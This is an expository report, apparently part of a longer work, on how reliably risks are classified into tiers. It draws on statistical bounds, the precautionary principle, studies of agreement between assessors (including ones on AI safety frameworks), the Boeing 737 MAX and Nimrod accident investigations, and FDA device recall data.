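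When they corrected the argument, the estimated risk was even lower. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for a particle collider. The formula shows that a tiny reported probability isn't enough to establish how large the danger is, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

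One objection is that an error could just as easily have made the estimate too high. This is right for a moderate probability, where the correction is small anyway, but when the reported figure is close to zero, the true probability can hardly be lower. Another objection is that the problem has no solution because no argument can be certain. Ord and colleagues answer that a separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt, because both would have to fail. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments about black holes in this way, each meant to hold if the ones before it were wrong.

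The same reasoning can change a tier. Suppose assessors calculate a 0.1% chance that a system belongs in the higher tier, far below the 2% threshold. They also think there is a 5% chance that their analysis misses something important, in which case they would have no idea which tier is right and would put the chance at 50%. The overall probability is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6%, so they should choose the higher tier. Nearly all of this comes from the chance that they are wrong, which they can reduce more effectively by getting an independent analysis than by refining the original one.

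### What a run without failures shows

Testing can also check an analysis, but it has strict limits when the event is rare. The chance of never seeing an event of probability *p* in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can conclude only that the risk is probably below 1%.

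Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for critical software. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. To show by testing alone that a program will probably run for a billion hours, engineers would need to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

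Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid this limit. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

Engineers can start with what they know about how a program was built and how similar ones have performed, but Littlewood and Strigini find that this helps less than people hope. If a development method has succeeded in all 20 of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at 21/22, or about 95%. This is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Engineers also cannot safely assume that two programs written by separate teams will fail independently, since both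 teams may struggle with the same difficult cases.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence. They deny that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 1 in 10,000, as some people have taken it to do. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, which shifts the main doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right.

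These results apply, with some care, to an AI model that has never succeeded at a dangerous task. If it fails in 100 independent attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% for its chance of success per attempt. If the true chance is 1%, a user who makes 100 further attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A low success rate therefore gives little protection when failed attempts take little time or money and the user can recognise a success.

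The bound covers only attempts like those in the test. Running the same task 100 times shows little about other tasks, and 100 attempts with poor instructions or missing tools show little about what the model could do for a user with better instructions and tools. The attempts must also be independent. If the model fails every time for the same reason, such as a broken tool, the testers learn about as much as they would from one attempt.

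But the model's true chance of success could be far below a 3% upper bound, or even zero, and testers may have other good evidence that it is very low. For example, a model that cannot do the easy parts of a task is unlikely to complete the whole, and its failures on those parts may be more convincing than a hundred failures at the full task. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all such information and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later decision calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds. To apply the expected-loss rule, assessors need the probability they actually believe, taking into account their doubts about the test.

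### The precautionary principle

When nobody can give even a rough probability, many governments and international agreements appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a weak version, that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, calls for precautions even if some cause-and-effect links are not established, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

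The best argument for the principle is that it works like insurance. People buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire, and governments spend heavily to prevent attacks that will probably never happen. Waiting for proof can mean acting only after the damage is done, as happened with asbestos. Who bears the burden of proof also matters, because the company that profits from a product is usually best placed to study it. If a lack of evidence counts in the company's favour, it has less reason to look for problems.

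Decision theory also supports this. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. People may be unable to assign precise probabilities and so decide as if the odds were unfavourable, or they may know the odds and still give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because both regulation and its absence create risks. For example, surgeons could stop using morcellators to avoid spreading cancer, but more women might then have open surgery, which is riskier. The principle therefore seems to count against both using morcellators and stopping.

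Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to assume that nature is benign. A new technology therefore seems to need precautions, while people don't notice the illnesses it might have prevented.

Defenders of the principle have tried several replies, and Steel finds problems with most of them:

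- Apply it only when the evidence of harm passes some minimum. But the evidence that the precaution itself is harmful may pass it as well.
- Apply it only to the danger under discussion. A surgeon who gives antibiotics to prevent an infection is then taking a precaution, even if the drugs encourage resistant bacteria. But there is no good reason to ignore the resistance.
- Give more weight to the duty not to cause harm than to the duty to prevent it. But regulating is also an action, so this would count against many regulations.
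- Restrict it to cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is cheap and sure to work, and every alternative could end in catastrophe. This version, from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, is coherent, but critics say that such cases are too easy to need a principle.

Steel thinks the most promising reply to Sunstein's objection is proportionality, the principle that the response should match the size of the risk, though it needs more development before it answers the objection. Tiers are one way to apply this principle. A higher tier usually requires more evidence rather than a ban, so the precaution is less likely to cause serious harm itself. The expected-loss rule also answers part of the objection, because it counts the losses from both mistakes.

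However, the rule needs a probability, and worst-case reasoning is a poor substitute for one. If *U* is larger than *C*, an assessor who considers only the worst outcome will always choose the higher tier. Every system would then be in that tier, and the few available evaluators would have no way to decide which systems deserved the most attention.

Asking assessors to show that the probability is below the threshold is more practical than asking them to estimate it exactly. With *C* = 1 and *U* = 50, they would choose the higher tier unless they had good reasons to put the chance of underclassification below 2%. Automatic class III and Anthropic's 2024 requirement for a rule-out work roughly this way, though neither sets a numerical threshold.

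Even then, someone has to decide which dangers to consider, since assessors cannot rule out every danger they can imagine. The philosopher Hopster writes that scholars of the principle seem to agree that it applies only to realistic possibilities. For a new technology, people have to judge which possibilities are realistic with little experience to guide them.

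## Whether different assessors reach the same classification

If two qualified people read the same description of a system and put it in different tiers, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can therefore test a classification method without knowing the correct tiers, by giving the same cases to several assessors and comparing the results.

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which assessors agree, but it can be misleading. Suppose two assessors each put 90% of systems in the lower of two tiers, choosing at random. They would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, they have made up less than half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement:

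(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A weighted version counts classifications that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

### Car hazards

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) describes a workshop with 12 engineers from Europe and North America who had worked on car safety assessments. In three groups of four, they rated two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. Each group had to agree on severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

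The researchers ran four 25-minute rounds and moved people between groups after the first and third. Before the third round, they handed out rules that tied severity and controllability to quantities such as speed and distance. The table shows the groups' ratings. QM (quality management) is the category below ASIL A.

| Round | Rules? | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
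|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

If each hazard has one right level, at least four of the six ratings in the first round must have been wrong. In the second round, one group would have required only ordinary quality management for a collision that the other two groups rated ASIL C.

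The rules helped less than the researchers had hoped, and controllability ratings varied more after the groups received them. The rules left out details such as the type of collision, so each group made its own assumptions and in effect rated a slightly different system. In the last round, every group arrived at ASIL A, but one rated severity higher than the others did, so it must have rated exposure or controllability lower.

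The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest rating. For the collision, however, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability. The standard's wording may be part of the reason. Krisper points out that exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of the operating time it takes up. Drivers often reverse out of parking spaces, for example, but spend little of their driving time doing so.

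This was a small experiment, and a driverless pod is an awkward case for a standard that bases controllability largely on what drivers can do. Agreement was much higher in a set of 3,000 hazard assessments from real car projects, all concerning unintended acceleration or torque. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two engineers review each assessment independently after training on the same definitions and borderline cases, and the two agreed about 90% of the time. However, they were checking ratings that other engineers had already made, which makes agreement easier, and the figure covers written descriptions as well as ratings. Assessors who share training and are rating a familiar fault probably do agree more often than assessors without shared training who face a new kind of vehicle.

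Wu and colleagues also gave the task to nine AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The most accurate model matched the engineers' ASIL in 53% of cases. When the models saw a few worked examples, they rated 14.9% of the engineers' ASIL A to C hazards as QM. When the researchers also told them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. Newer models may do better, but an engineer who uses a model for a first draft should be most suspicious of its low ratings.

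### Safety functions and risk matrices

There is less evidence about how much assessors differ on industrial safety functions. Researchers at VTT, a Finnish research centre, asked analysts to assess the same machinery hazards using the methods of two standards. VTT's *From risks to requirements* covers nine cases on mobile work machines and nine in a robot cell, with 299 risk estimates in total. The researchers thought it debatable whether either method gave the right results, and said that users would at least have to calibrate the method to their industry.

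The same analysts can reach different classifications if they use different methods. *Risk Graphs and LOPA Viewed through a Lens of Application* (2018), a conference paper on process safety, warns that the risk graph and layer of protection analysis can give conflicting results, although they look alike to a casual observer. A company that can choose its method may therefore have some freedom to choose its safety integrity level (SIL).

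Risk matrices have had more testing. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities and travel. Assessors sometimes gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced this variation to differences in people's beliefs and worldviews, which better instructions would not remove.

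In *Are We Objective?*, Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019) asked 77 professionals at four Melbourne water authorities to assess the risks of seven fictional projects. Four of the projects were routine, such as replacing a pipe along a busy road, and three were unusual, such as recycling water for drinking. Each person scored likelihood and consequence using their employer's procedure, and the researchers put the combined scores on a scale with a maximum of 25.

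For every project, the lowest score was 1 or 2 and the highest was at least 20. The researchers estimated that the range containing about 95% of the scores ran from low to extreme risk for six of the seven projects, and from low to high risk for the pipe replacement. Scores also varied widely within each authority, so differences between employers' procedures cannot be the main explanation of the variation.

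Safety researchers David Provan and Drew Rae criticised the study on their podcast, The Safety of Work. In the episode *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, they note that each project description was only a couple of paragraphs long. Participants had to guess what could go wrong and what precautions the crew would take, then sum up the whole project in one number. Rae also called the statistics "a little bit dodgy", with some reason, since the estimated range for recycled drinking water reaches 29 on a scale that stops at 25. But the raw scores still show that the disagreement was large.

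Assessors seem to agree more often when they answer narrower questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight raters assessed security threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. They answered 21 specific questions about each threat, and the researchers derived its severity band from the answers. Any two raters' answers led to the same band 92.3% of the time, although this figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

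Assessors using the same detailed rubric can still disagree when the evidence is ambiguous. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the controls and were within one point on 96.7%, for a weighted kappa of 0.58. They tended to disagree when a document described a control but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. The same problem often arises with AI developers' safety policies, because they describe safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect.

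### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts others, such as choosing between job applicants, in a high-risk class with much heavier duties. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the draft Act. It put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in lower ones, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The institute produced only one set of answers, so the study did not test agreement between assessors, but two companies could easily have resolved the unclear cases differently.

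The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 added an exemption for systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that removes duplicate job applications might qualify, while software that ranks the applicants would not. The Act also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. These should help with common products, but the exemption requires a further judgement. The company making that judgement has to document its reasons, but it also benefits from the lower classification.

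### Thresholds for advanced AI

No comparable experiment has given several teams the same evidence about an advanced AI model and asked each to judge which of a developer's thresholds the model had crossed. The closest case is a real disagreement in which METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its automated research threshold in July 2026. The evidence on what experts think about thresholds in general is better.

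In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The researchers, from Oxford University, the OECD and GovAI, averaged the answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

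They were more divided about what thresholds should do. Some of their widest disagreements were over whether to define any thresholds by training compute and whether to use capability thresholds to decide if development should pause. On average they were exactly neutral about a strict rule against deploying any system above a risk threshold, mainly because they did not trust current estimates of risk.

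People who worked in the private sector were less supportive of outside scrutiny. They slightly opposed using training compute to pick out models for closer examination (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). They also showed less support for requiring companies to notify an independent public body after crossing a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). Self-interest could explain this, but so could better knowledge of how crude a measure compute is. Even experts who agree on principles might put the same model in different tiers.

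To reach the same classification, different assessors would need thresholds they could all apply in the same way, and the companies' policies seldom provide them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

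Stelling and colleagues found three parts of the policies consistently weak:

- Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. They concentrated on known categories such as weapons and hacking.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.
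- Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI were mostly descriptions of open research questions.

Vague wording can also hide a change of standard, because a company can interpret "acceptable" more generously without rewriting its policy. The scores are partly subjective. They measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company may do more in practice than its score suggests. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

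### Noise, bias and shared mistakes

Assessors' errors are noise when they vary at random, some too high and some too low, and bias when they lean the same way. Adding assessors can reduce noise but not a bias they all share. Suppose each assessor has a 30% chance of choosing too low a tier. If three assessors work independently and the majority decides, the chance of too low a tier falls to about 22%. If they all make the same mistake for the same reason, such as pressure from an employer, it stays at 30%.

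Noise can also turn into bias. The chance that at least one of the three independent assessors classifies the risk too low is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A company that could collect three opinions and submit the lowest would underclassify about two-thirds of the time, even if every assessor was honest.

There is less direct evidence of bias than of noise. Khastgir and colleagues say that car makers are always drawn towards lower ASILs because higher ones make development more expensive. This is plausible, but their workshop did not measure it, which would have required comparing ratings by people who would bear the cost with ratings by people who would not. The experts in the Oxford survey worried that AI companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44), but that too is an opinion. The 15 fuel storage studies give mixed evidence, since their weaknesses mostly made the risk look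 smaller but their recommended SILs were often cautious.

Even perfect agreement would not show that a classification is right. Khastgir and colleagues cite a review of quantitative risk analyses which argued that requiring a single method would make results more consistent without ensuring that they were accurate. Their own rules often rated a pod travelling at 11 to 16 km/h as easier to control than a slower one at the same distance and time to collision, and they told participants not to question the rules. Groups that applied those ratings faithfully would all have reached the same doubtful answer. The FDA's morcellator clearances were similarly consistent, though none measured the risk from hidden cancers.

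## What accident investigations show about early misclassification

Agreement studies show that assessors often differ, but they don't track what happens when a wrong rating goes uncorrected. Accident investigators can do this by following a single rating from the first assessment to the harm. Two well-documented cases are the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months, and Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

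### How Boeing rated MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

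In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a function could go wrong and rate the severity of each, which determines the development assurance level. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing had rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. A major failure is two levels below a catastrophic one and could reduce the crew's control or increase their workload.

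The rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately relieve the extra force on the controls, and would follow memorised procedures. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

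Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but the testers did not simulate the cause of the failure. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not evaluated how all this would affect pilots' ability to choose the right procedure. Boeing had defined the system too narrowly, much as the FDA had when it reviewed the morcellator without considering undiagnosed tumours.

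FAA guidance often allowed pilots one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found no studies that supported these figures. In one NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

Boeing also had its own evidence. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator session in 2012. One pilot reacted in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether to rate the failure as hazardous, or as catastrophic "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing rated the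 failure hazardous for that manoeuvre, a tight turn outside normal flight. It recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no sign that the FAA had received any of them.

The hazardous rating came with a numerical target of at most one failure in 10 million flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had met it by taking credit for how rarely the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range, which it put at 1 in 1,000. The function itself could then fail once in 10,000 hours:

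10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

The panel thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. In a layer of protection analysis, a credit of that size would lower the required SIL by three levels.

### How MCAS changed after the rating

At first, MCAS worked only at high speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall, so in March 2016, a year before the FAA certified it, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

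Raising the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer to 2.5 degrees made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have reached the old limit in about two seconds, before a typical pilot reacted. Under the new limit, it could keep moving the stabilizer for about nine seconds. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees of movement, while one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5.

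Boeing redid only part of the assessment when it extended the software to cover low speeds as well as high ones. The NTSB reports that pilots tried the new version in a simulator and that Boeing kept its earlier ratings. But Boeing did not update its safety analysis, because it considered high speed the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks or failures for any version after the one limited to high speeds.

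Boeing also had a broader analysis of how failures would affect the whole aircraft. For the angle of attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. Its engineers therefore missed a simpler and presumably more likely failure, a single false reading, which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

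Boeing decided that repeated MCAS activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would rebalance the aircraft each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Indonesia's investigators concluded, in a passage quoted by AirlineRatings, that the assumptions about the crew were "incorrect and inconsistent" with a hazard rating of "major".

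### The single sensor and the FAA's review

The aircraft had two angle of attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. According to the Indonesian findings, as AirInsight quotes them, for a failure rated major, Boeing did not have to do a failure modes and effects analysis, which works out the consequences of each component's failure, or a fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to its possible causes. It would have had to do both for a failure rated hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design in which one failure could cause the accident.

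These checks would probably have caught the reliance on one sensor, because a fault tree would have made it easy to see that a single false reading could trigger MCAS. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who also did certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. When another engineer asked about faulty readings in June 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down. A formal analysis would have given someone a reason to check that answer.

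Even a hazardous rating might not have made Boeing change the single-sensor design, because Boeing had already given that rating to the failure outside normal flight and still kept the design. Only a catastrophic rating would clearly have forced a change, and Boeing could have reached that rating only by giving up the assumption that pilots would react in time. The most useful check was therefore a simulator test, run before Boeing chose the rating, with all the alerts and with pilots who did not know what was coming.

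The rating's effect on the FAA's review is harder to establish. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve certification work on its behalf. It originally kept the review of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. A rating of major gave the FAA less reason to look closely, but so did the way Boeing described MCAS. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees planned to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The FAA was also short of staff. The office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500.

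The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but there is some evidence against this. The House committee reports that the FAA's draft review after the first crash found no breach of FAA rules. It also cites experts who told a Transportation Department committee that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". More review would have helped only if the reviewers had questioned the assumptions about pilots, and the FAA's guidance supported those assumptions.

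### Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft, in service since 1969, had been dangerous for years before anyone tried to classify the danger. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes for the UK government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

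Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct in a bay next to a fuel tank. The danger built up in three steps. The original design included a hot-air duct, in about 1979 the manufacturer added an air-conditioning unit fed by hot air, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent mid-air refuelling equipment.

The best chance to find the problem came between 2001 and 2005, when the Ministry of Defence had a safety case drawn up for the Nimrod. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work. Its staff had to list the hazards in each part of the aircraft, rate their severity and likelihood, and show how the RAF could control them. A project team at the ministry managed the work, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

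According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. It presented the task as complete and did not tell the ministry how much remained. QinetiQ supported the result without properly checking it. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself, on a basis Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. It judged a fire in the bay to be improbable and therefore rated the risk as tolerable.

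An unclassified hazard should at least have prompted someone to find out more, but once the team called it tolerable, nobody had to do anything. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, but those responsible for the safety case did not revisit its fire rating in response.

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork confirming what they already believed. The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft did not have the permanent refuelling equipment for about two-thirds of those years. Safe flights in that period showed little about the risk of fuel escaping during refuelling.

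If the team had rated the fire risk as unacceptable, the ministry would have had to reduce it or stop flying the aircraft in that condition. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. This seems likely, because the fuel pipes and the hot duct were in the same bay, where an inspector could see them. Practical remedies were also available, since the RAF stopped using the hot-air system in flight after the accident and later ended mid-air refuelling of Nimrods.

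Boeing's engineers may have viewed their hazard assessments similarly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a perception that Boeing used them to document a design it had already chosen. Boeing had also reused parts of the previous 737's safety analysis without enough evaluation. In both cases, people relied on an aircraft's good record after changes had made the aircraft different in an important way.

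### The reforms

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors. The FAA's summary of its review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabilizer movement as separate safety issues.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most relevant was that manufacturers should re-examine any assessment, for the MAX and all other US-certified airliners, that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking account of every alert the crew might face. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions and then require manufacturers to use them.

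Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For modified airliners, the Act requires the FAA to mandate a whole-aircraft assessment of each significant design change, using realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must update the assessment after later significant changes and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. The FAA must also itself review the assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain findings on critical design features. These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS. The law remains in force, but parts of it depend on the FAA writing detailed rules and guidance.

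The FAA's rule on system safety assessments took effect on 26 September 2024. It standardises how manufacturers analyse failures across aircraft systems, and it limits designs in which a hidden fault could leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. An advisory group had recommended such changes in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA in 2019 to speed them up. The rule is useful, but it would not necessarily have changed the MCAS rating, because engineers still have to predict how a crew will respond to rate a failure's severity. It also applies mainly to new applications, so it does not by itself reopen the ratings of aircraft already in service.

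In 2010 Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority, now part of the Defence Safety Authority, to regulate military flying independently of the teams that manage the aircraft. Haddon-Cave had also recommended shorter safety cases that focus on the main risks and that the people operating the aircraft can understand.

### How far two accidents can be generalised

Investigators can use flight recordings, internal documents and interviews to show in detail how a wrong rating leads to an accident. Some of the evidence on the MAX is especially strong because it dates from before the crashes and does not depend on anyone's memory or later judgements. This evidence includes the slow reaction in the simulator and the missing analysis of the enlarged MCAS.

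Claims about what would have prevented an accident are less certain. The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the report's definition of a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Investigator Nurcahyo Utomo told reporters that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been missing, according to Malaysiakini. The severity rating was therefore important to the explanation, but nobody can say how much of the blame it deserves.

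Hindsight also makes some warnings look clearer than they were. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and found that engineers had asked the right questions about MCAS. Engineers on a large project raise many concerns, and most of the systems they worry about never cause a crash. To judge whether Boeing should have acted on these warnings, a reviewer would need to know how many other concerns looked as serious at the time.

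Accident investigations also cannot show how often classifications are wrong. If manufacturers rated 1,000 functions as major and two of them later caused crashes, investigators would find the same two errors whether 2 or 200 of the ratings were too low. Any other errors would stay hidden until the right combination of faults occurred, which on some aircraft would never happen. Reports on incidents during AI testing have the same limitation.

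Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models. Airliners in general have a very good safety record, with about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before the 2019 review. That record could mean that the assumptions are right for most failures, or that they are wrong for many failures that rarely happen. The review the NTSB recommended for all other airliners could help settle this, because it would include aircraft that have never crashed.

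## What recall and registry data show about medical device classes

Accident investigations start from classifications that ended in disaster, but device regulators also keep records of the many devices that caused no trouble, so researchers can compare how often devices in different classes go wrong. They mostly use FDA's records of recalls, in which a maker removes a device from use or corrects it, sometimes only by changing the label. A class I recall is the most serious kind, for a fault with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, whereas class I devices are those with the lowest risk.

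### Which devices makers recall

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined how the devices in the 113 high-risk recalls of 2005 to 2009 had reached the American market. Eighty (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval, and eight were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the process needed reform.

But far more devices take the 510(k) route. Only about 1% of new device reviews followed the stricter route, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*. That 1% therefore accounted for 19% of the high-risk recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) counted every device that entered the market by either route from 2008 to 2017 and followed them to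 the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Allowing for time on the market, the rate of class I recalls was 7.3 times as high for devices with premarket approval. FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest devices and more often requires studies of them after sale, so the higher rate doesn't mean that approval makes devices more dangerous. The researchers also followed FDA in counting an approved device and all its later modifications as one device, which raises the recall rate per device.

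Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* can compare device classes within a single route, because FDA also cleared a few class III devices through 510(k). Class III devices made up 5.6% of the clearances that makers later recalled but only 1.7% of the rest. The classes therefore seem to sort devices by risk, at least roughly.

### When a recall is evidence of the wrong class

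A recall suggests underclassification only if review under the higher class would have had a good chance of exposing the fault. Zuckerman and colleagues thought that 12% of the 510(k) devices in their sample, about ten of 80, should have gone through premarket approval because they were for risky or life-sustaining uses. This is a much smaller and more direct estimate of misclassification than the 71%.

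Maisel attributes 28.4% of 510(k) recalls to design, 28.8% to manufacturing processes and 16.3% to materials or components. A clinical trial may expose a bad design, but it won't stop a factory from contaminating a batch later. Premarket approval does include inspections, which might catch some manufacturing problems.

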